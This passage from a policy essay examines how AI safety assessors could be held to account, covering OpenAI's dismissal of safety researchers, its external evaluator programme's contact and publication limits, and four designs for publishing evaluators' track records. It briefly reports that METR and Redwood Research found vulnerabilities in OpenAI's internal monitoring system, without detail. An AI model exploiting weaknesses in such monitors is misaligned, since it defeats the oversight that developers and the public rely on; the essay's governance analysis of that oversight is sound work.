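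Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the three to unlock their personal phones, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, on Signal, which OpenAI considered an unapproved app. OpenAI said this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

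Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether OpenAI enforced an ordinary rule about confidential information or dismissed employees for helping an outside evaluator. Other employees don't know either, and that uncertainty alone could make them cautious. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. This has not happened, since METR is one of the four organisations in the November programme.

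However, the programme's rules restrict contact with staff. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

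Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, so readers can at least see that something is missing.

No duty to publish track records existed when OpenAI dismissed the researchers, so the dispute does not show that such a duty would reduce candour. It could even support one. If the law required companies to give evaluators evidence about past judgements, an employee who did so through an official channel would have a stronger defence. Brundage and colleagues also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, which would cover evidence that managers would rather withhold.

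### Four designs compared

The costs in this table are rough rankings based on the work each design would involve.

| Design | Cost | What it reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent archive | Low | Original wording, dates and later changes | Outcomes, unless somebody adds them |
| Compulsory retrospective reviews | Moderate | Why judgements failed or held up | Easy comparisons between assessors |
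| Standard statistics | Moderate, once everyone agrees on definitions | Error rates side by side | The reasons for errors |
| Central body | High | Results of confidential judgements and blocked reviews | Most of the evidence |

A permanent archive would stop assessors from rewriting old judgements without disclosing it, and the other designs would be hard to run without one. It could also collect outcomes with little effort. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposed format for evaluation reports, would have each report link to a form for challenging its claims and name the team that must respond. Developers would publish their criteria and deadlines for deciding challenges, and confirmed findings would lead to corrections or further tests. However, each developer would rule on complaints against itself.

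If reviews were compulsory, assessors would have to answer questions that an archive leaves open. In the summer of 2026, for example, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in a version of OpenAI's internal monitoring system. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI told METR it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected the system in use, but METR had not evaluated this claim. A review a year later could show whether the patches had worked.

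Assessors shouldn't choose which of their own judgements are reviewed. Suppose a company makes 60 judgements in a year and six are wrong. If a regulator picks ten at random, there is a 68% chance that they include at least one of the six. The regulator could also review every judgement connected to a known incident. This would cost much less than reviewing all 60, and the company would not know in advance which ones would be checked.

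Standard statistics would allow comparison between assessors, but they would be premature for ratings of catastrophic risk. They make more sense for narrow claims that assessors test often, such as whether a filter blocks a particular type of request. Even then, regulators would first have to define a failure, and assessors would have an incentive to dispute the definition. The SEC took four years after Dodd-Frank to settle its tables for credit ratings.

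A central body is the only one of the four designs that could count judgements a developer has kept secret. Evaluators would deposit their conclusions with it before the developer saw them, so it could count an unfavourable review even if the developer then blocked it. Brundage and colleagues' proposed "auditor of auditors" could do this job, though their plan doesn't include it. OpenAI's programme has a limited version, because an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, but that committee belongs to the organisation under assessment. An independent body would need scarce experts and very good security, since a single theft could expose every company's secrets.

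### Who should have to publish

Laboratories have the weakest case for an exemption, since they judge their own products, hold most of the evidence and can afford the work. They should also have to publish a list of the outside reviews they have blocked or redacted.

Evaluators who charge fees should probably also have to publish their track records. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. In finance, independence rules sometimes treat a client as a concern once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. There are few leading AI developers, and an auditor with five equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each. A published record might show whether an auditor's errors consistently favoured its clients, though it would not remove the auditor's financial dependence on them.

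One argument for exempting non-profits that work without payment, such as METR and Transluce, is that heavy paperwork might stop them from doing the work at all. They also have less to gain from a favourable verdict, but they still depend on developers in other ways. OpenAI must approve the staff that Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, so Transluce has some reason to stay on good terms with the company. Evaluators can also have a financial interest without charging a fee. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, another organisation in its programme, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

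An assessor's legal form is therefore a poor guide to whether a law should cover it. The law could instead apply to any judgement that a developer relies on to release a model, use it internally or meet a legal requirement. That would cover METR's reviews of Anthropic but not an independent researcher who tests a public model and writes a blog post. Small non-profits could file their judgements in the archive, and the developer that relied on those judgements could pay for the retrospective review.

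Government institutes don't sell AI models, but they can still be wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, was wrong about how its test agents would behave. The AAIMES Network, whose members include such institutes, says its reporting principles should apply to all evaluators, including government agencies. Those principles cover methods, uncertainty and conflicts of interest, but not past accuracy. If a government wants private assessors to publish their mistakes, there seems little reason to exempt its own institute. The UK already requires its budget forecaster to publish its mistakes every year. An AI institute could follow the same schedule and put evidence that would help an attacker in a confidential annex. Someone outside the institute should choose which judgements it reviews.
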